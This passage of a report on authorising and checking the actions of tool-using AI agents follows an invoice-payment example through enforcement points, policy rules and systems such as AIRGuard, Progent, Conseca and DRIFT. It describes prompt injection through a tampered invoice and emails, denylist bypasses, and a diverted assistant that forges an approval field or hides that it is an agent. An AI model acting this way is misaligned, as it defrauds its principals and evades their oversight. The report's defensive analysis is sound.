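The new token can also last longer than the original. In the standard's delegation example, the new token expires 59 minutes after the one the client traded for it. The authorisation server can prevent this by making the new token expire no later than the original. It should also record which tokens came from which, so that cancelling Maya's grant also cancels the document agent's access. AIP prevents a later block from extending the expiry time, but its first version has no working revocation system and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. At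 120 calls a minute, the 30-minute token in Prakash's research example could allow up to 3,600 calls after withdrawal.

An agent may also have received the same access from two people. Suppose Maya and Priya, a colleague in procurement, have each allowed the document agent to read invoice 4417. The company can draw this as a delegation graph, with people and agents as points and grants as arrows. The agent has access if at least one path of valid grants leads to it from someone entitled to give that access. If Maya withdraws her grant, the agent can still read the invoice through Priya's. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that follows this rule.

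It makes sense for the agent to keep its access if it is still working for Priya, because otherwise Maya could interrupt Priya's work by cancelling her own task. But the agent should not use Priya's grant to finish the task that Maya cancelled. Each call has to identify the grant it relies on, and the file store has to check that this grant is still valid. The agent should also keep its access only if the two grants are independent. If Priya received her access from Maya, withdrawing Maya's grant should remove Priya's as well.

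If the company suspects that someone has taken over the document agent, it has to block the agent itself, as in an emergency shutdown, because removing one grant would leave the attacker with the other.

### Queued actions that outlive their approval

Some actions happen long after the agent requests them. Suppose Maya approves the payment to Arden at 17:00 on Thursday, and the assistant places it in a queue for the bank's Friday morning run. On Thursday evening, Maya moves to another department and loses her payment rights. If the company checked her authority only when the payment entered the queue, the bank will still send the money on Friday.

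Checking the original token on Friday would not solve the problem. A 5-minute token would have expired by then, so the company would block every queued payment, including those from people who still have the right to make them. A token that lasted until Friday would be easier to steal and harder to withdraw. South notes that long tasks can outlast their first tokens and need a secure way to renew them and a way to revoke them promptly.

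A better approach is to store the approved details in the queue and check current authority just before the payment. Blackburn and colleagues also propose reserving part of the available budget so that two queued payments cannot both rely on the same money. For Arden's invoice, Friday's check would cover Maya's current limit, the assistant's ceiling, the account in the supplier register and whether anyone has already paid it.

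A failed check is not always a reason to cancel the payment. Arden has still delivered its goods, and Maya was entitled to approve the payment on Thursday. If she has only changed jobs, the company could hold the payment and ask her successor to confirm it. If someone else was using her account, the company should cancel the payment and investigate. The queue therefore needs a record of why Maya lost her rights.

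Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent may also carry on after the main agent has changed its plan, and that an agent may keep a copy of a file after losing access to the original. If Maya cancels the task after the document agent has read the invoice, revoking its access will stop it from opening the PDF again but will not remove the text from its memory. The company has to tell the agent to stop and delete its copy, and cannot recover anything the agent has already sent elsewhere.

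## Checking each action before it runs

The authorisation server has issued the assistant a token for one payment to Arden. The token prevents a wrong payment only if something checks the payment instruction against it before the money moves. Every tool call needs this check, because the assistant may have read a tampered invoice since the previous call.

### The path of one request

An enforcement point intercepts each call and carries out the decision, and a decision point computes that decision from the policy. Both can be part of one program, but separating them lets several enforcement points share the same rules. The payment to Arden might take this path:

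1. The assistant makes a tool call to pay £1,840 to Arden's registered account for invoice 4417.
2. The enforcement point holds the call and verifies the assistant's certificate and token.
3. It sends the decision point a description of the subject, action, resource and context.
4. The decision point looks up facts that the call should not supply, such as Maya's current limit and Arden's account in the supplier register.
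5. It applies the rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask for approval".
6. If the answer is "allow", the enforcement point passes the call to the resource, which here is the payment service. Otherwise it returns an error or contacts Maya. It logs the decision in every case.

Complete mediation, one of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, requires every access to a protected resource to be checked. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies it to agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The agent has no network route to the cluster's control interface and can change the cluster only through tool servers behind a gateway. The gateway checks both the caller's identity and the arguments of each call.

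One tool call can also have many effects. If the assistant calls a bulk-payment tool, a check on the call alone may treat fifty payments as one action. The enforcement point has to check each payment or block the tool.

### Where to put the check

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a trade-off in where to place a check. A check close to the resource is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task and may have none about why the agent is acting.

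| Place | What the check can see | What can go round it or escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The user's request, the plan, earlier steps and each proposed call | Code that contacts a service directly, or an agent on another framework |
| Tool gateway | The tool's name, its arguments and the caller's token | Direct web requests, database connections, shell commands and local file access |
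| The service's own interface | The exact operation and the current state of the resource | Little within that service, but a call may pass because the service cannot tell which task it serves |
| Browser traffic | The requests that the browser sends to websites | Tools that work outside the browser |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections | A permitted connection used for the wrong purpose, such as a payment to a thief |

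A tool gateway is fairly easy to add because the agent only needs a new address for its tools. Errico (2026) proposes a specification for such controls, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, and notes that the gateway receives calls and results but not the user's original request, unless the application passes it on when the session starts. Without the request, the gateway can enforce a £2,000 ceiling but cannot check whether Maya asked for this payment. Operating-system checks have even less information about the task, and Errico's specification treats them as a backstop that cannot by itself support decisions that depend on what the user wanted.

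Rules about clicks and keystrokes make little sense for agents that work through a browser, because the same click can open a menu or send money. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a research system that checks the browser's HTTP requests instead. Whether the agent clicks "Pay" or presses Enter, the website receives a payment request. These checks work only if ceLLMate has a reliable description of what each request does, which it gets partly from the website's developers.

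Rules in the service's own interface can still apply when an agent bypasses the gateway. In Podala Narasimha's example, the Kubernetes interface refuses any request from an agent's account to delete certain workloads or reduce them to zero running copies. The same rule applies to anyone using a stolen agent token. However, the rule recognises agents by account name, so it would not apply to an agent using a person's credential. The paper proposes this design but does not measure how well it works.

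A company will usually need several of these checks, and restrictions can get lost between them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service validates the credential and lets the agent write to Bob. Let P be the set of effects that the approved policy permits and C the set that the controls together let through. The controls preserve the policy only if

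C ⊆ P.

A token that authorizes payments in general would violate this condition unless the gateway had already checked the payment against Maya's grant. Controls that block some permitted payments also satisfy the condition, but Arden might then have to wait to be paid.

### When the object changes after the check

A check may approve a name that refers to something else by the time the action runs. Suppose the gateway looks up "Arden Supplies" in the register, finds the correct account and allows the payment. It passes only the name to the payment service, which looks it up again. If someone changes the supplier's entry between the two lookups, the service pays an account that the gateway never checked.

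Coding agents have the same problem with files. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes an incident affecting six coding assistants. A link in the project pointed to a file in the user's home directory. The approval dialogs showed the link's name, so a user could approve what looked like an edit to a project file while the assistant changed the one in the home directory.

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), runs the agent in a sandbox whose only route to files, programs and the network is a separate program called the broker. The broker identifies the file, program or address a request refers to and applies the policy to that object. When it carries out the request, it checks that it has reached the same object. If the policy requires approval, the approval covers that object and can be used only once.

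In the invoice case, the gateway could replace "Arden Supplies" with the account number before applying the policy, then pass that number and the version of the register entry to the payment service. The service would pay that account, or refuse if the entry had changed. If it looked up the name again instead, it could pay a different account from the one the gateway checked.

Commey tested ZTAC against 74 attacks, including replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents:

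| Control | Attacks that succeeded, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| A list of permitted tools | 66 |
| The list plus a sandbox for commands, similar to those in deployed agents | 56 |
| ZTAC | 2 |

Both successful attacks on ZTAC hid a secret in traffic to a permitted address. ZTAC held another 14 attacks for a person to review, so whether those succeeded would depend on the reviewer. It completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, asking for approval eight times, but only four of seven longer workflows. Speed was less of a problem, since a request that did nothing took a median of 4 milliseconds.

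Commey designed both the system and the attacks, so independent attackers might do better. While building the test suite and reviewing the code, Commey also found eight flaws in ZTAC. Seven of them were gaps between a name and an object, so such gaps are evidently easy to create, even for someone looking for them.

Less strict remedies have had smaller effects. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, describes a study that combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and merging separate tool calls. Together, these reduced the share of agents' runs with a check-to-use flaw from 12% to 8%. The study's tests differ too much from Commey's to compare the results directly.

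### The invoice policy as rules

The company can write its policy as rules about the subject, action, resource and context:

Prohibitions are checked before any other rules. Rule F1 denies any request by an agent to assign a role. Rule F2 denies a payment if the destination account differs from the supplier's account in the register.

Rule A1 allows a read if the file is the one named in the grant and the grant is valid. Rule A2 allows the invoice assistant to make a payment if the amount is within both Maya's limit and the assistant's own ceiling. The invoice, amount and account must also match those in the grant, the grant must be valid and unused, and the approval must be signed for that payment.

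Default
D1  Deny everything else.
```

For a request r, let F(r) be true if any prohibition matches, and A(r) true if any permission matches. The decision point allows the request only if

A(r) ∧ ¬F(r).

A permission added later therefore cannot override a prohibition. If A2 lacks only the signed approval, the enforcement point can request it from Maya instead of refusing.

Denial by default protects the company from actions that nobody thought to prohibit. A denylist, by contrast, permits everything that isn't on it. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. A language model proposed bypasses for each list, and the researchers ran them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Denial by default isn't always practical, though. ZTAC allows a coding agent to use any path in its workspace that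 no rule covers, because new files can have almost any name.

Three calls from the invoice case show how the rules work:

| | Payment to the registered account | Payment to the new account | Administrator role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The assistant, for Maya | The assistant, for Maya | The assistant, for Maya |
| Action | Pay | Pay | Assign role |
| Resource | £1,840, account in the register | £1,840, account in the PDF | Supplier register |
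| Context | Valid grant, signed approval | Valid grant, no approval for this account | No grant covering roles |
| Matching rule | A2 | F2 | F1 |
| Decision | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Deciding attribute | Maya's approval | The account number | The kind of subject |

F1 doesn't match the proper payment because the action is a payment, and F2 doesn't match because the two account numbers agree. The amount is below Maya's £10,000 limit and the assistant's £2,000 ceiling, and the other details match the grant, so the decision depends on whether Maya has approved. For the new account, F2 ends the evaluation before any permission matters. F1 does the same for the role request.

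### When the agent supplies the deciding attribute

These results depend on where each attribute comes from. *Authorization Architectures* warns that if the system cannot reliably supply facts such as a task's purpose or the source of its data, attribute rules either block too much or rely on attributes from the model they are meant to control.

Suppose a developer adds an "approved" field to the payment call, and the assistant fills it in. A diverted assistant could set it to "yes" and pay without asking Maya. The decision point should ignore this field and verify her signature instead.

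The account comparison fails in a similar way if the assistant supplies both numbers, so the decision point has to read the register itself. Otherwise, the assistant could copy the thief's account number from the PDF into both the payee and registered account fields, and F2 would compare the number with itself. A2 would still refuse the payment because Maya's grant names a different account, unless the assistant had also drafted the grant from the PDF.

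The assistant might hide that it is an agent by making the role request through Maya's signed-in browser. F1 would then not match, because the request would appear to come from a person. But Maya has no permission to assign roles, so the default rule would still deny the request.

The assistant has to supply the amount and the payee's account because they are part of its instruction. This is safe if the payment service pays exactly the values that the decision point checked. A false amount in the call then changes the payment being checked, so it cannot disguise a different one.

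The policy also needs a rule for missing attributes. If the register is offline, some policy software might treat F2 as not matching and go on to check the permissions. The enforcement point should refuse the payment until it can make the comparison. Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes policy rejects requests that the system cannot evaluate, and tool calls fail if Errico's gateway is unavailable.

### How AIRGuard separates authority from risk

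AIRGuard, which Qin and colleagues published in May 2026, applies similar checks to agents with many kinds of tools. It first converts each tool call into a normalised action, so one rule can cover both a shell command and a web service that send a file. It then compares the action with an authority record, which describes what the agent may do and who gave it permission.

For the attempt to pay the account in the PDF, the two records might look like this:

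| Record | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised action | Capability | Pay |
| | Target | The account in the PDF |
| | Expected effect | £1,840 leaves the company |
| | Influencing resource | The invoice PDF |
| Authority record | Issuer | Maya |
| | Subject | The assistant, in this session |
| | Scope | Invoice 4417 and Arden's registered account |
| | Lifetime | Until the task ends |
| | Allowed capabilities | Read and pay |
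| | Default behaviour | Ask Maya |

The issuer must be a trusted source of authority, so a record naming a web page or a tool result as its issuer is invalid. Authority for a single step can be narrower than that for the task but never wider. AIRGuard also labels the trust level of the action's target and of the resource influencing the action. These labels affect how closely it examines the action, but even a trusted document cannot issue authority.

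In this example, "pay" is an allowed capability, but the account is outside the scope, so the authority record does not cover the action. For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates whether the risk is low, ambiguous or high. It checks whether the task needs the action's expected effect and whether the action resembles a known attack. Before a script runs, for example, AIRGuard may check whether its code reads credentials or contacts an outside server.

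AIRGuard then chooses from seven responses: allow, audit, ask the user, inspect, sandbox, quarantine or block. A risk estimate can make the response stricter but can never authorise an action that the authority record does not cover. One way to write this is to rank the responses by strictness. If c is the mildest response that the authority record permits and q is the response suggested by the risk estimate, the decision is

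d = max(c, q).

If the payment to the new account looks routine, q may be "allow", but AIRGuard still asks Maya because c is "ask". A high-risk estimate could raise the response to "block".

The paper is inconsistent about auditing. One passage rules out treating an uncovered action as a routine "allow" or "audit", but another lists auditing as a possible response to such an action. If auditing logs the action but lets it run, only the first passage preserves the rule.

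### What AIRGuard achieved

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 50 harmless tasks and 91 attacks, many of which use skills (reusable packages of instructions and scripts). DTAP-150 has 100 attacks and 50 harmless tasks in areas such as finance, law and file management. The table shows attack success rates and the share of harmless tasks completed, with and without AIRGuard.

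| Benchmark | Model | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, AIRGuard | Harmless tasks, undefended | Harmless tasks, AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap | Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 3.3% | 88% | 84% |
| AgentTrap | Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88% | 84% |
| AgentTrap | GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% | 8.8% | 94% | 90% |
| AgentTrap | GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% | 9.9% | 94% | 94% |
| DTAP-150 | Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 6% | 94% | 76% |
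| DTAP-150 | Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 1% | 90% | 72% |
| DTAP-150 | GPT-5.4-mini | 22% | 4% | 86% | 75% |
| DTAP-150 | GPT-5.3-codex | 27% | 3% | 90% | 78% |

AIRGuard reduced successful attacks for every model, with the largest drop for GPT-5.3-codex on AgentTrap. On DTAP-150, however, the share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell by 11 to 18 percentage points.

How AIRGuard compares with two other defences, ARGUS and MELON, depends on the benchmark. ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence supports the agent's decisions, and MELON re-runs the agent with part of its input masked to detect injected instructions. On DTAP-150, agents completed 52% to 60% of harmless tasks with ARGUS and 42% to 52% with MELON, well below the rates with AIRGuard. But on AgentTrap, ARGUS had the same attack success rates as AIRGuard with the two Claude models, and it allowed slightly more harmless work with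 Sonnet 4.6.

Some of the smaller differences may only reflect variation between runs or differences in set-up. For example, with GPT-5.4-mini on AgentTrap, AIRGuard reduced successful attacks from 12 to 8, while ARGUS and MELON had more successful attacks than the undefended agent.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether they could simply put AIRGuard's policy in the prompt. They did this only for GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150:

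| Version | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the prompt only | 17% | 86% |
| Full AIRGuard | 4% | 75% |

The instructions helped a little, with no measured reduction in the number of harmless tasks completed. Enforcement outside the model produced most of the improvement and also caused the loss of useful work.

Some of AIRGuard's successes came from broad restrictions. In one AgentTrap case, a skill's packaging script would have removed safety instructions from a project file. AIRGuard stopped it because the agent had no authority to execute anything, a restriction that would also have stopped a harmless script. In another case, the attack was meant to make the agent produce a misleading ranking of suppliers. AIRGuard blocked the agent from reading the supplier list and then allowed seven other reads, and the agent never produced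 the ranking.

Seventeen AgentTrap attacks still succeeded across the two GPT models. In 11 of these, AIRGuard did not classify the decisive action as risky. It also needs to intercept tool calls before they run, so it cannot control side effects hidden inside a tool server or code that runs outside the guard.

### Fixed rules or a model that judges each call

A fixed rule gives the same answer whenever its inputs are the same, however persuasive the invoice is. A model that judges each call might be right most of the time, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit the remaining 1% even if it correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests. Suppose each attempt has an independent chance e of getting past the model. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

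1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01 and independent attempts, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. The model may reject repeated attempts for the same reason, but an attacker can search for wording that works and reuse it.

Fixed rules fail in other ways. They are only as good as their attributes and the people who write them, as the fragile lists of forbidden commands show. They also handle vague requests poorly. In Errico's example, a user asks an agent to "clean up my test data", which requires deleting some database records. Prohibiting all deletions would block the work, but permitting them all could let the agent delete customer records. A model can at least estimate which records the user meant.

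Errico would let context override a default denial when it clearly shows that an action fits the user's intent. This gives the judge more power than AIRGuard gives its risk estimate. The user's request is a legitimate source of authority, but a model that has just read a malicious document may misinterpret it. Errico's specification also includes a "defer" response, which suspends an action when information is insufficient or contradictory. This is safer than making the model choose between "allow" and "deny" if the missing information comes from a trusted source.

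AIRGuard still partly depends on interpretation, because it has to turn the user's request into an authority record. Qin and colleagues say future versions need narrower task authority and more consistent use of model-based risk estimates. The results therefore don't show how much a model judge adds to the fixed checks.

*Authorization Architectures* recommends fixed checks for limits that must never be broken, and risk scores for deciding when a permitted action needs more scrutiny. Both suit the invoice case. If Arden usually charges about £400, a model could flag the £1,840 invoice and have the payment service ask Priya as well as Maya. But if the account number doesn't match the register, the payment should fail even if the model gives the invoice a low risk score.

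## Changing permissions while a task runs

The invoice rules in the previous section depend on the company knowing in advance which calls the payment will require. Suppose the PDF refers to purchase order 812, and the company expects staff to compare an invoice with its order before paying. Maya did not mention the order, so the assistant has no permission to open it. The same PDF contains a new bank account number and a request for an administrator role. Acting on any of the three would require extra authority, and all three reach the assistant in the result of one tool call, but only the purchase order is a legitimate reason to grant it.

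*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with email. A user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's message "TODOs for the week" requires. The message asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs tools the user never mentioned. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent can't post the summary if a defence refuses every new permission, but accepting them all would let the agent forward the whole inbox.

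Many instructions in outside content are useful, so ignoring them all would not help. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. They tested two filters that look for injected instructions, and agents using them completed almost no tasks.

### How Progent checks a change

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, under conditions on the arguments such as a maximum amount, a list of recipients or a text pattern. As in the invoice policy, prohibitions override permissions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. By default, Progent responds to a blocked call by sending the agent an error message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

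Before the agent reads anything, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so this model sees no hostile text. After each tool call, Progent may update the policy:

1. A model sees the tools, the user's request and the call, but not its result. It decides whether the result could justify a change.
2. If so, a model reads the result along with everything else and writes a candidate policy.
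3. A solver compares the candidate with the current policy. Progent adopts the candidate automatically if it allows nothing new, and otherwise asks for approval.

Hiding the call's result in the first step prevents text injected there from triggering an update after a call that should not lead to one, such as sending an email. This protection is partial, because the agent may have chosen the call after reading hostile text earlier. The model in the second step reads the latest result in full, so an attacker may be able to influence the candidate. Progent therefore relies on the third step to catch any new permission.

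Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion if not. A policy that drops one permission and adds another is therefore an expansion, even if it allows fewer calls in total. An informal passage in the paper describes an expansion as a strictly larger set, which would miss such exchanges, but the formal definition and the algorithm both use containment.

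A rule such as "amount at most £2,000" covers too many calls to compare the two sets call by call, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. For each tool, the solver checks whether any combination of arguments would pass P′ but fail P. If one exists, the change is an expansion. No language model takes part in this comparison, so persuasive wording in an invoice cannot affect it.

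### Three policies for one invoice

For Maya's request, the policies might develop like this:

| Policy | Written after | Calls allowed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | Maya's request | Look up Arden in the supplier register; read invoice 4417; pay £1,840 to any account | None, as this is the first policy |
| P₂ | The register lookup | As P₁, but payment only to Arden's registered account | Narrowing, applied automatically |
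| P₃ | Reading the PDF | As P₂, plus reading purchase order 812 | Expansion, needs approval |

Suppose the injected text instead causes the model to replace Arden's account number with the thief's. The new policy would allow no more calls than P₂, but the payment to the thief is not in A(P₂), so the solver classifies the change as an expansion. It also classifies the purchase order and administrator role changes as expansions. The solver can identify changes that add authority, but someone still has to decide which of them are legitimate.

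The order of the steps also matters. If the assistant reads the PDF before it looks up the account, it sees the thief's number while P₁ still allows payment to any account. It could then pay the thief without any change to the policy. Rule F2 in the previous section would stop this payment by comparing the account with the register. Progent's own rules cannot make this comparison because they check a call's arguments only against fixed values.

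Progent can enforce F1, which stops agents from assigning roles, as a generic policy. People write these fixed rules, and Progent applies them before the task's policy. However, a generic rule that allows a call also takes precedence over the task's policy. If a generic rule allowed the assistant to read all invoices, the assistant could open Arden's twelve earlier invoices no matter how narrow the task's policy was.

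### What the guarantee leaves open

Between approved expansions, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same:

A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker fully controls the model that writes the updates.

Progent does not prevent harm done through permitted actions. An attacker might persuade an agent to choose a worse product from several permitted ones, or to include false information in its answer. Progent's rules also don't count calls, so P₃ would let the assistant pay Arden twice unless an update removed the payment rule after the first payment.

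The guarantee also doesn't correct a bad first policy, because the solver has nothing to compare it with. If P₁ is too broad, later policies can be narrower and still allow a theft. This is a realistic worry. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark called AuthBench, on which leading models both withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that tasks didn't need. Making the model more cautious would not be enough, because it might remove the wrong permissions.

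A mistaken approval has a similar effect. Once someone approves the thief's account, the payment is in the allowed set, and the solver uses it as the new starting point.

Automatic narrowing also gives an attacker a way to disrupt a task. Injected text could lead the model to remove the payment rule, and the assistant would then need approval to restore it. Arden might be paid late, though no money would go to the attacker.

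*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) favours computing permissions when someone assigns the task, arguing that nobody can misuse a credential that the system never issued, however capable the agent becomes. This is a good reason to start with few permissions, but it doesn't help the assistant when it discovers during the task that it needs access to order 812.

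### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and on ASB, which covers ten other settings. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The share of harmless tasks that agents completed changed little on either benchmark. Most of the ASB failures that Shi and colleagues examined involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

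These results do not measure monotonic confinement, because Progent automatically approved every expansion. The solver could flag a dangerous change but not stop it. The low rates instead show how well a model wrote the policies and how well Progent enforced them. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, and compared it with three others on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Treatment of policy changes | Attack success |
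|---|---|---|
| Updates disabled | The first policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Automatic denial | Progent applies narrowings and refuses expansions | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | Progent applies all changes | 1.0% |
| Manual approval | A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Automatic denial, the closest test of the guarantee, did only slightly better than automatic approval. Most of the improvement came from the first policy alone, which left few attacks for the guarantee to stop.

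For the 0% result with manual approval, Shi and colleagues assumed a very careful reviewer who would never allow money transfers to unrestricted recipients and would reject any attempt to add a malicious address. The result doesn't show how ordinary users would perform with Progent.

Progent would rarely have interrupted users on AgentDojo, where only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. An agent doing less predictable work would probably need approval more often. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. Shi and colleagues also used generic policies to allow harmless read-only tools throughout, which removed a common reason to request more access.

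The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both as the agent and to write the policies. Newer models can be harder to attack even without Progent, which can leave less room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, for example, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it.

A weaker model may write worse policies. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, tested Progent with GPT-4o-mini and measured attack success rates of 9.4% on AgentDojo and 15.8% on ASB. Their own system, DRIFT, had rates of 1.4% and 4.8%. They had an interest in their own system doing better, and may have used an earlier version of Progent, but their results suggest that the 1.0% may not apply to every model.

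AgentDyn is a harder test of changing permissions. All 60 of its tasks require the agent to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside content. The tasks take about seven steps on average, compared with three or four in AgentDojo, and give the agent more tools. Li, Wen and colleagues report that Progent completed far fewer tasks as the number of tools grew, because the model struggled to write accurate policies for them. CaMeL, which fixes its plan at the start, completed none when Li, Liu and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini. Maya's company needs an assistant that can pay its suppliers as well as resist attacks.

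### Conseca: a policy from trusted information only

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system developed at Google that also has a model write a policy for each task. The model sees only the request and information that a developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's name, email addresses and file names. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy, which stays the same until the task ends.

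Conseca's policy never changes during a task, so it cannot expand while the task runs. Conseca therefore provides monotonic confinement, although Shi and colleagues write that it cannot because it does not verify the policies that its model generates. Conseca's method is simpler than theirs, but it cannot approve a legitimate new permission during a task.

Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The policy model cannot read the email, so it cannot predict which actions the manager will request. For the same reason, it could not anticipate purchase order 812.

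In a small test with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an agent completed an average of 14.0 out of 20 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that prohibited every change to files or mail. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one. In that task, the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, so the planted email looked like part of the user's request.

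One of their example policies shows how a small mistake can weaken strict enforcement. It is meant to allow replies only to colleagues at work.com but, as printed, it looks for "@work.com" anywhere in the address. It would therefore always accept an address ending in "@work.com.example.net", which an outsider could control.

### DRIFT: a model judges each departure from the plan

DRIFT can add permissions without asking the user. A model first writes a minimal sequence of tool calls and a checklist of the arguments each call should have. If the agent departs from this plan, DRIFT sorts the new call into one of three classes:

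- "Read" calls only retrieve information, and DRIFT approves them automatically.
- "Write" calls create, change or delete data.
- "Execute" calls affect outside parties, for example by sending an email.

For the last two classes, a model checks whether the call fits the user's intent. If so, DRIFT adds the call to the plan; otherwise, it asks the user. Before the agent stores a tool result, another component removes any instructions in it that conflict with the user's request.

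Automatically approving reads would let the assistant read order 812 without interrupting Maya. But the assistant could also read the twelve earlier invoices, or another supplier's invoices, so this approach suits tasks where disclosure is not a concern. Reading more also exposes the assistant to more hostile text.

Li, Liu and colleagues measured what each part of DRIFT adds, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

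| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Plan that can change | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| Plan that can change, with instructions removed | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |

Allowing the plan to change recovered about three quarters of the lost work but more than doubled the attack success rate. Removing hostile instructions then brought the rate below the fixed plan's. The fixed plan did particularly badly on tasks of three or more steps. In these tests, DRIFT treated every request to the user as refused, so a real user might have allowed more useful work, and perhaps more attacks.

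Progent's fixed initial policy did not cause a comparable loss of useful work. One likely reason is that DRIFT's plan specifies the order of tool calls, whereas Progent only limits which calls the agent may make. Progent's tests also used a stronger model and allowed read-only tools throughout.

DRIFT and Progent differ mainly in who can approve new permissions. DRIFT lets a model approve a risky call, so an attacker who deceives the model can gain a permission. Progent can require a person's approval, but it loses this advantage when it approves every expansion of permissions automatically.

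### Permissions that end with the step

An extra permission should last no longer than the step that needs it. Progent's rules have no expiry times, so the assistant could keep reading order 812 until a later update removed the rule allowing this. This hardly matters for one order, but it would if the company had opened the whole order archive to settle a dispute.

A company can instead grant temporary elevation, which adds permissions until a set time. Let P be the current policy, E the extra rules that allow calls, and t_E the time at which they expire. The policy at time t is

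P ∪ E if t < t_E, and P otherwise.

Removing rules that allow calls can only narrow a policy, so ending the elevation needs no approval. The system should remove E rather than restore a saved copy of the old policy. If the assistant pays Arden during the elevation and an update then removes the payment rule, restoring P₂ would bring that rule back and allow a second payment.

A time limit does little to prevent harm from a permission that can do serious damage in one use, such as permission to make a payment, so the company should also limit the number of uses. For order 812, permission to read it once within the next few minutes would be enough.

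An approval can also become outdated before it expires. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) proposes cancelling an approval if the context, the rule, the input or the output changes after the review. If someone amended order 812 after the assistant got approval to pay £1,840, the assistant would have to ask again. If no qualified reviewer responds by the deadline, the system must postpone or stop the action and never treat silence as approval. Zabolotnii has tested these rules only on constructed cases, but the deadline rule is easy to justify for payments because a late payment is easier to fix than a stolen one.

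Short elevations lead to more prompts, since each one that expires too early produces another. Some coding tools let users choose how long an approval lasts. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish one-off approvals from those that last for a session or longer. Users who are tired of prompts have a reason to choose the longer approvals.

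### Approval fatigue

An approval protects a task only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates alone don't show that users are careless.

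Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product. Even so, the decline is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

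Some users give an agent standing permission instead of approving each command. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Even users who read a prompt may not learn from it what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

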